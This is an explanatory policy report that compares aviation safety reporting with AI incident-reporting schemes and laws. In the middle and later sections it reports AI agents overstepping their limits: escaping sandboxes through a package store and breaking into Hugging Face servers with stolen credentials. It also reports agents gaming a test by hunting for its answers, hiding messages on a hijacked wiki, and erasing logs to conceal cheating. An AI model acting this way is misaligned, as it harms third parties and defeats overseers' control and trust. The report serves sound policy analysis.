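Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, once used the system after clipping the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Accascina explains that another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's rules, a report like this goes through the following steps:

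1. The pilot sends NASA a form describing what happened. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They forward reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the national accident investigators, with copies to the FAA. These reports keep their names.
3. If the report describes a hazard that someone should fix, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it.
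4. Analysts group reports of the same event and may phone the pilot for more detail.
5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts remove other identifying details, add selected reports to a database that anyone can search, and destroy the originals.

Two rules protect the pilot. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. The FAA might still learn of the violation from another source, such as a controller. It could then record a violation, but under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it would not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

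- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof, so NASA doesn't need to keep a list of who has reported. A scheme for AI agents could copy this by sending each company a signed digital receipt and then deleting the company's name.

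NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026, nearly half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 35 alerts, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). In total, it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. The FAA found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for it. The FAA warned the local control centre and scheduled a correction, which NASA can't order itself.

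### What the reports can't show

In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), NASA warns users of its data not to infer from the reports how common a problem is. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. These might cover more than half of all such events, or only a small fraction. One area may seem more dangerous than another just because its pilots know about the reporting system and are more willing to use it.

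NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and now receives nearly 12,000, but the increase doesn't measure a change in how dangerous flying is. NASA treats the number of reports as a minimum for the number of events. Even that minimum holds only if the reports are accurate, and NASA doesn't investigate them.

NASA considers the written narratives more valuable than the counts because they explain why something happened. That makes the system harder to copy for AI agents. A pilot can explain a misheard instruction without revealing an airline's secrets, but an explanation of why the bank's agent used a password would draw on the trace, which could reveal confidential information.

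Narratives are also hard to anonymise. NASA's public records give only the month and a six-hour period, and replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". But in one record from October 2025, a member of a search-and-rescue team describes demonstrating a particular model of cargo drone at a conference outside the county where the team had permission to fly. Anyone who attended could probably name the team. A company that described an unusual agent failure in its own words could be just as easy to recognise.

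### Routine analysis of flight data

Flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) is the routine analysis of data that aircraft record on ordinary flights. An airline that wants to know how often its pilots descend too fast just before landing can use software to check each recorded flight against a limit, such as 1,000 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet. Unlike NASA, the airline can then calculate a rate by dividing the number of flights over the limit by the number of flights recorded.

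The analysts normally work without the crew's names. A "gatekeeper", usually a member of the pilots' union, can find out who was flying and ask them what happened. The airline sends the FAA summary statistics and keeps the detailed recordings.

Flight operational quality assurance programmes are voluntary, but an airline must get its programme approved if it wants legal protection, as the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* explains. Under 14 CFR 13.401, the FAA may not use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must send the FAA summary statistics, according to the agency's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001).

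Another set of rules, 14 CFR Part 193, lets the FAA keep voluntarily submitted safety information from the public. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) applied those rules to this flight data. A federal statute in *Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code also limits what the FAA may release, and covers flight data and several kinds of voluntary report.

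Airlines and pilots had resisted these programmes because they feared FAA penalties, freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits, according to AVweb's *FOQA*. The rules deal with penalties and public requests, but they bind the FAA and don't stop a court from ordering an airline to give its recordings to someone suing it. Airlines take part anyway, which suggests a scheme for AI agents could work without complete immunity. The programme is still voluntary, and the FAA moved to renew it in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light* (2026).

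The bank could handle its agents' traces in much the same way. Its software would check every session for logins with credentials the bank had not issued to the agent, and the bank would share only the rate of such logins. Someone the developers trusted could ask privately about any session that needed explaining. This would probably have caught the login to the live database, which a voluntary reporting system would have missed because the developer saw only a passing test.

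Outsiders have a harder time judging what flight data has achieved. NASA can point to a corrected chart, but an airline that changes its training because of its own flight data has little reason to publicize the change.

### Pooling data from competing airlines

One airline's recordings can't show whether a problem is specific to that airline or affects everyone who uses a particular runway. The FAA launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007 to answer such questions. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, operates it.

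Airlines give MITRE access to flight data and safety reports after removing the crews' identities. A board of government and industry members decides what MITRE may study. MITRE combines the data and sends the FAA and the participants results that don't name the airlines. An airline can compare its own rate with the average for the others, but can't look up a competitor's. The agreements behind the programme bar the FAA from using the data for enforcement, and the limits on public disclosure apply here too.

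MITRE uses contracts and a trusted staff to do what secure aggregation does with cryptography. The airlines have to trust MITRE with detailed records, but MITRE can then go back to those records to answer new questions.

Removing names offers little protection when few companies contribute. If only two airlines use an airport and their pooled total is nine events, the airline that had four knows that its competitor had five. MITRE and the board can refuse to release such a figure, but then nobody else learns about the problem at that airport.

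Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will analyse it well. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. In March 2026, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA "lacks an integrated approach" to analysing incursion data, according to AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*. The 44% increase was from nine serious incursions to about 13, which could be chance. The inspector general's finding is more worrying, because the FAA has had decades to organise its data and a new scheme for AI agents would start from nothing.

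### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most direct attempt to copy aviation's safety reporting is SAFE, an exchange that members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first draft, and the Linux Foundation cites NASA's reporting system as a precedent.

Members would have to report break-ins, breaches of confidential information, certain near misses, and cases where an agent kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. A company would have to report even if it thought its agent was in a simulation, because under the draft, as quoted by Axios, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

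The draft sets these deadlines, according to Axios and Cybersecurity Dive:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data has credibly been exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
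| 90 days | Give an update on fixing the problem |

Members would preserve the agent's trace and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend shared controls. It might also publish tests and detection rules that any company could use. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

In some respects, SAFE would be closer to an accident investigation than to a confidential reporting system like NASA's. NASA passes accident reports to other agencies and doesn't investigate the rest. It also destroys the original reports, while SAFE's members would have to preserve the evidence. NASA hides who reported, whereas a company that published its own report after 30 days would usually identify itself. SAFE's supporters make the two systems sound more alike than they are. The Linux Foundation describes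 NASA's system as a way to analyse flight accidents, and Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that it allows investigations using data from flight recorders.

SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as the current request for comments. More than 120 organisations belong to the alliance, but Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Their models had caused the break-ins that preceded the proposal, so without them SAFE would miss some of the most important cases.

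### A neutral receiver

Pilots trust NASA partly because it neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. SAFE's draft calls for independent governance that no single vendor controls. But Accascina, who otherwise thinks the comparison with aviation is sound, objects that the draft gives no public institution a role like NASA's. The companies that set up the exchange would shape what counts as an incident and which lessons reach the public.

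Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions. The company involved could correct errors but would not decide alone whether publication was safe. NASA already does something similar by publishing its database and a monthly newsletter.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a system meant to make the choice of receiver matter less. It sends one report to everyone who needs to see it, because reports of a flaw that affects many companies' models often reach only one company. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations.

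Reports about AI agents therefore have no neutral receiver yet, but this is probably one of the easier conditions to meet. The FAA met it by paying NASA, which already had the expertise. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including systems run by regulators as well as by other agencies, so NASA's arrangement is not the only model.

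### What a safe harbour can and can't do

A safe harbour can make reporting an incident cheaper than staying silent. Suppose a company would pay a $1 million penalty if a regulator learned of an incident, and the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out without a report. Staying silent costs the company $50,000 on average, while reporting costs it $1 million. If a safe harbour waives the penalty, reporting costs only the work involved, perhaps $10,000.

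But if the chance of discovery is 0.1%, silence costs only $1,000 on average, so the company is better off staying silent, even with complete protection. A safe harbour gives companies a reason to report only if they think they might otherwise be caught.

Pilots often have reason to think so. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores points out that air traffic controllers can see what is happening without a report, while an AI oversight body would depend on companies to volunteer evidence. The bank's incident fits this description, because nobody outside the bank could have seen the login and the bank itself didn't notice it. Accascina conceded this but replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists.

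A safe harbour also has to specify whose claims it blocks. NASA's system protects pilots from FAA penalties, but not from lawsuits by people they have harmed. Similar protection would leave the bank open to claims from its customers and the vendor. The bank and the vendor could settle claims between themselves by contract, but a legislature would probably have to limit the customers' claims. People whose records leaked might then get no compensation.

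SAFE's draft offers neither kind of protection. *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The newsletter argues that an opposing lawyer can demand the evidence members preserve to help others learn. Companies would then have a reason to record less. This seems to be the most serious objection to the draft, although companies may have to preserve evidence after a serious breach whether or not they join SAFE.

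The exceptions to the FAA's waiver would need rewriting too. A pilot who has broken a rule in the past five years loses the protection, which may be reasonable for one person, but a bank with thousands of agents could lose it within weeks. The waiver also covers only inadvertent violations, and "inadvertent" is harder to define for agents. The bank didn't intend its agent to log in to the live database, but a regulator might treat the incident differently if the bank had switched off permission checks to save time.

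The FAA's less famous Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program may be a better model because it covers companies. According to the FAA, it gives airlines and manufacturers incentives to find, report and correct their own violations. A similar rule for agents could protect the bank only if the bank also removed the old passwords from its files.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they report in good faith. The deposit would give them something to lose even if outsiders rarely discovered incidents, though someone would still have to judge whether they were reporting in good faith.

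In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended trying out safe harbours alongside mandatory reporting of near misses and rules on what data developers must preserve. Flores doubts legislators would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's break-ins. A pilot limited to near misses might be easier to pass, because fewer victims would lose the right to sue.

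### Recorders, and lessons that lead to fixes

Boitano compares the software around an agent to a flight recorder because the software can monitor everything the agent does. The comparison is good in one respect, because the software can record every session automatically. A deployer could therefore calculate rates as an airline does, without waiting for someone to report a problem.

Flight recorders measure quantities such as height and speed, which mean the same thing at every airline. AI agents' logs have no agreed equivalent. For example, companies can count different events as misuse of a credential. The logs also contain customers' data and working passwords, whereas a record of a plane's descent rate reveals nothing about its passengers.

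When a report identifies a confusing airport marking, the airport can repaint it, but an AI agent's failure may have no such fix even when the cause is known. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that agents' failures often come from behaviour that varies between runs, so there may be no patch to issue. Krell still supports SAFE and expects near misses to be its most valuable reports. Other companies running similar agents would want to know when an agent tries to cross a boundary and fails, but such attempts never make the news.

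Krell may be too pessimistic about fixes. Even if a vendor can't stop its model from using stray passwords, the bank could stop leaving them in old files. Many aviation fixes similarly change charts, markings and procedures, because nobody can stop pilots from mishearing instructions.

### Who takes part, and why

A few dozen airlines operate nearly all US airline flights, so the FAA can negotiate with each of them. AI has few leading model vendors but a huge number of deployers, many without a safety team. A scheme for vendors alone could be as manageable as the airlines' but would have the same problem with anonymity. If six vendors took part and only one sold the kind of agent described in a report, readers could identify it even with its name removed. A scheme for deployers would have many more participants, making each harder to identify, but it would need automatic reporting because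 thousands of companies can't all attend meetings or fill in long forms.

Airlines also have a commercial reason to help one another, because a crash at one can make people afraid to fly with any of them. The pilots who file reports have a more personal reason, since their own lives are at risk. AI companies' interests are more mixed. A bank that reads about PocketOS's deleted database may become warier of all coding agents, or it may switch from the agent involved to a competitor's. And when an agent breaks into another company's systems, much of the harm falls on people who never chose to use the agent.

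The alliance is counting on the security industry's habit of sharing information about attacks, but that habit mostly concerns attacks by outsiders. A company presents itself as a victim when it shares a hacker's methods, but it may be admitting fault if it reports what its own agent did.

### The regulator behind the scheme

NASA's system depends on the FAA even though it keeps reports away from the agency. The FAA can offer pilots relief from penalties only because it can fine them and suspend their licences. It can also act on what NASA finds. An industry exchange with governments as observers can do neither, and its strongest sanction would probably be to expel a member.

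No US agency has comparable power over companies that run AI agents, although some jurisdictions already require AI developers to report certain incidents. The federal government has started to take a larger role. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process.

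If the same officials receive the reports and decide on penalties, the process will resemble the FAA's original 1975 programme more than the version NASA ran from 1976. Developers may still report dramatic events like the visa applications, which others are likely to discover, but they would have less reason to volunteer quiet failures like the bank's.

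## What must companies already tell governments about AI incidents?

Most existing rules require AI developers to report severe events one at a time. The best test of these rules so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials decided the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified EU authorities.

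### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not allowed to reach the internet or contact agents working on other tasks. But the agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store with its own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got out of their sandboxes through Artifactory.

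The trouble began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. More notes followed, and agents began using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a later alert didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

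OpenAI had two more warnings before the break-in, according to its August technical report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents in ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed Artifactory, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the known flaws and told its maker, JFrog. Testing resumed on 7 July.

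The next day, agents found another way to the internet and rebuilt the message board. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and newly discovered flaws to run code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also copied production credentials and four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

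Most of the agents already had the answers. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent obtained its answer, so they kept going to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### How the break-in came to light

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards on commercial models blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company.

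Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

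ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying OpenAI didn't know what had happened until Hugging Face's post. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's alert came three days after the post and concerned its own systems. But without Hugging Face's investigation, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that its agents had attacked another company.

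OpenAI also contacted the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used. It invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the models' behaviour. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The independent investigation therefore did not cover the warnings in May, although OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

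### Thresholds, deadlines and recipients

The time limit for reporting an incident usually starts when a company becomes aware of it. For OpenAI, that date could be late May, 27 June, 5 July or 20 July, depending on what legally counts as the incident.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
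| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour report |
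| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

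The Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Commitment 9 of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets more precise deadlines. Signatories, including OpenAI, have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 20 July and the five-day limit applied, its first report was due by 25 July. The code then calls for updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

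*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that Article 55 applies to models on the EU market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, which probably strengthened the case for reporting. If the prototype had been the only model involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report.

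In a second incident, in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that it was unclear which reporting deadline applied, because nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but wouldn't say when OpenAI sent it. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

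Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 73 sets a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The European Commission (2025) explained the distinction in draft guidance. Most of the duty falls on the system's provider, who must report to the authorities in the country where the incident happened.

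The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postpones the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, Article 73 has little practical effect. The delay does not affect Article 55.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way. The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control.

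The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the Hugging Face break-in might meet some of these conditions but probably not all, because it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and the link to a future catastrophe was weak. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

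In a technical report published 16 days later, OpenAI disclosed that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating, which strengthened the evidence of deception. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot". The link to catastrophic risk is still debatable, but the case for treating the break-in as reportable is stronger than it was when Snow spoke. California has not changed its position, however. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

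The threshold is circular. Someone has to investigate an incident to find out whether a model deceived its developer and what this implies about catastrophic risk, but officials may not hear of the incident until someone has answered those questions. Arnold and Llerena want laws to require reports of surprising capabilities and failed safeguards even when nobody has been hurt.

California would learn little even from a reportable incident. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the agent's trace or an analysis of the cause.

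Legislators chose a narrow law partly in response to objections. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, they dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

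### The federal government's requests

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists several laws that may apply anyway. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that misrepresents how safe its product is.

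The Trump administration has mostly asked companies to cooperate. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could check whether a company records incidents properly, but an audit does not provide a regular supply of incident data.

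The administration went further in October by demanding immediate disclosure, and Emil Michael is designing the process. On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, including one called "Notify Government". It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task.

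This definition doesn't require harm, so it seems to cover the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki. It might also cover the bank's agent, if its login counted as significant. It excludes actions directed by an attacker, such as those the retailer's agent took when it followed planted instructions. Investigators may therefore need the trace to find out where an instruction came from.

The agencies also want to hear about near misses, according to Hoefer. But they wrote the practices mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers.

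A disclosure process also depends on who detects the incident. In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened the delay of more than two months by at most a few days.

The rules for companies that report incidents are still changing. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that in November the White House's AI task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. The independence of one recipient, NIST's AI centre, which helped write the practices, is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says that officials at the centre have been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)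 lists information sharing among the areas that still need work.

Congress is considering bills that would require some reporting, including Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act and a proposal to cover AI attempts to evade human oversight. None had become law by early December.

### Which laws could support routine data?

The bank's incident would probably fall outside all four duties in the table. Nobody was hurt, the coding agent isn't a high-risk system under EU law, and the American laws cover model developers. If the bank is in the EU, it might have to tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering that the agent had copied customers' records. The authority couldn't tell from one bank's breach report how often agents misuse passwords.

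Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring safety telemetry. Under it, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This is called post-market monitoring, and it is already done for medicines and medical devices. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes incident reports as the core of the same surveillance system.

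Article 72 would give a provider of loan-screening software a legal reason to ask banks how often its agents exceeded their permissions and how many applications they screened. The provider could then calculate how often this happened per application. But the provider keeps the data and uses it to check its own system's legal compliance. Authorities can ask for documents, but providers don't have to send them regular totals. Article 72 also excludes most coding agents, and the Digital Omnibus delays its practical effect along with Article 73's.

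The code of practice for general-purpose models could be useful sooner. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release, and a serious incident report should include related patterns from that monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office could ask for the same data at fixed intervals, without waiting for a serious incident. A vendor might then report the number of unauthorised logins per million tool calls. Vendors would still need agreed definitions and their customers' help with counting.

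California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an annual report with anonymous totals of critical safety incidents. The three-month schedule would suit telemetry, but the threshold for a critical safety incident would be too high. If the Hugging Face break-in doesn't qualify, the annual total could easily be zero in a year with many serious failures.

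### Legal limits on sharing

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor can often process a customer's data only on that customer's instructions, so it can't simply reuse prompts for its own safety research. The regulation doesn't cover truly anonymous totals, but it does cover the work of calculating them from traces that contain personal data. The bank could avoid much of this problem by counting events on its own machines, if it had a legal basis to do so and the counts were large enough not to identify an employee.

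**Trade secrets.** Information generally counts as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sending it to an official who must keep it confidential normally preserves that status, but posting it on a shared industry database could end that status. The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information. California lets companies remove sensitive details from the safety plans they publish, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*.

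**Public records.** A company may worry that a competitor or journalist will request its incident report from the government. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law. The federal public-records law exempts confidential commercial information, but a requester can challenge a refusal in court. But Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws stop agencies from sharing what they learn about models used inside companies, even though federal officials may be better able to act on it.

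Competitors that exchange detailed data about their products risk breaking antitrust law, because the exchange can help them coordinate. Until 2023, US antitrust guidance for healthcare described a fairly safe way to share prices and costs. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic needed at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The authorities withdrew the guidance, so meeting these conditions no longer guarantees safety, but lawyers might still look for them. Six AI vendors would be enough contributors, though the largest might well supply more than 25% of the data.

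Reporting separately to a regulator raises fewer antitrust concerns than sharing data with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is also narrow in scope. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) notes that the agreement covers national security and public safety risks, but that details of how members use it are unclear.

### Seven proposed changes

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, argued in September 2026 that existing rules neither bring incidents to light reliably nor ensure that other companies learn from them. It pointed out that EU law doesn't require an independent investigation even when a company reports. It made seven recommendations:

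1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to the company responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

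The Hugging Face case supports several of these. If companies had been required to report near misses during testing, a regulator might have learned of the alert on 27 June or the compromise of Artifactory discovered on 5 July before the agents attacked another company. With better tracing, Hugging Face could have learned whose agents were in its systems. An independent investigator with wider powers could have examined what OpenAI did about the warnings in May.

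A rule requiring vendors to keep every trace would conflict with zero data retention, which protects privacy. A rule that applied only to developers' own tests would avoid most of that conflict, and it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Other laboratories also relied on records of their tests when they searched old logs.

### The case against reporting more

Some lawyers and companies worry about the work of reporting. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* calls the draft form for high-risk systems extensive and the deadlines short. A company might have to fill in the form while still trying to stop the incident. Hoefer adds that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when.

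Arnold and Llerena accept that broader reporting duties need to be less burdensome. They suggest a simple notice at first, with a full report once the company has dealt with the incident. They would also let companies submit some reports periodically, or combine them into anonymous totals.

The number of near misses is a good reason to report them as totals. In OpenAI's replay of past coding work, a monitor found behaviour that users would strongly object to in 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's endings. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day, as Uber does, would have about six cases a day, or 2,300 a year, if the same share went wrong. A thousand such companies would produce 2.3 million reports a year, far more than officials could read. If the companies sent weekly totals instead, officials would receive 52,000 short tables a year, which software could add up. Officials could then reserve individual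 reports for the most serious cases.

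## Could a regulator rely on this data to oversee the whole industry?

A regulator could easily read a thousand short tables a week, but it would also need to know whether the figures were accurate and how much agent use they left out. US officials have faced both questions with automated cars since 2021, when they ordered companies to report crashes.

### The US order on automated-vehicle crashes

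The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes meeting certain criteria if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving within set conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the order names 106 companies and should produce about 9,574 reports a year. At two hours per report, the work amounts to roughly ten full-time jobs across the whole industry.

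The order filled a large gap. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that older rules produced only quarterly reports, which did not show whether a car had automated features and covered a death only if someone had alleged a defect. Reports under the new order have contributed to many investigations of driver assistance.

Outsiders can download most of the data. A 2026 paper on insuring automated vehicles, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used it to count 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The paper estimated mileage from Waymo's announcements, because the order doesn't require companies to report it.

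| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
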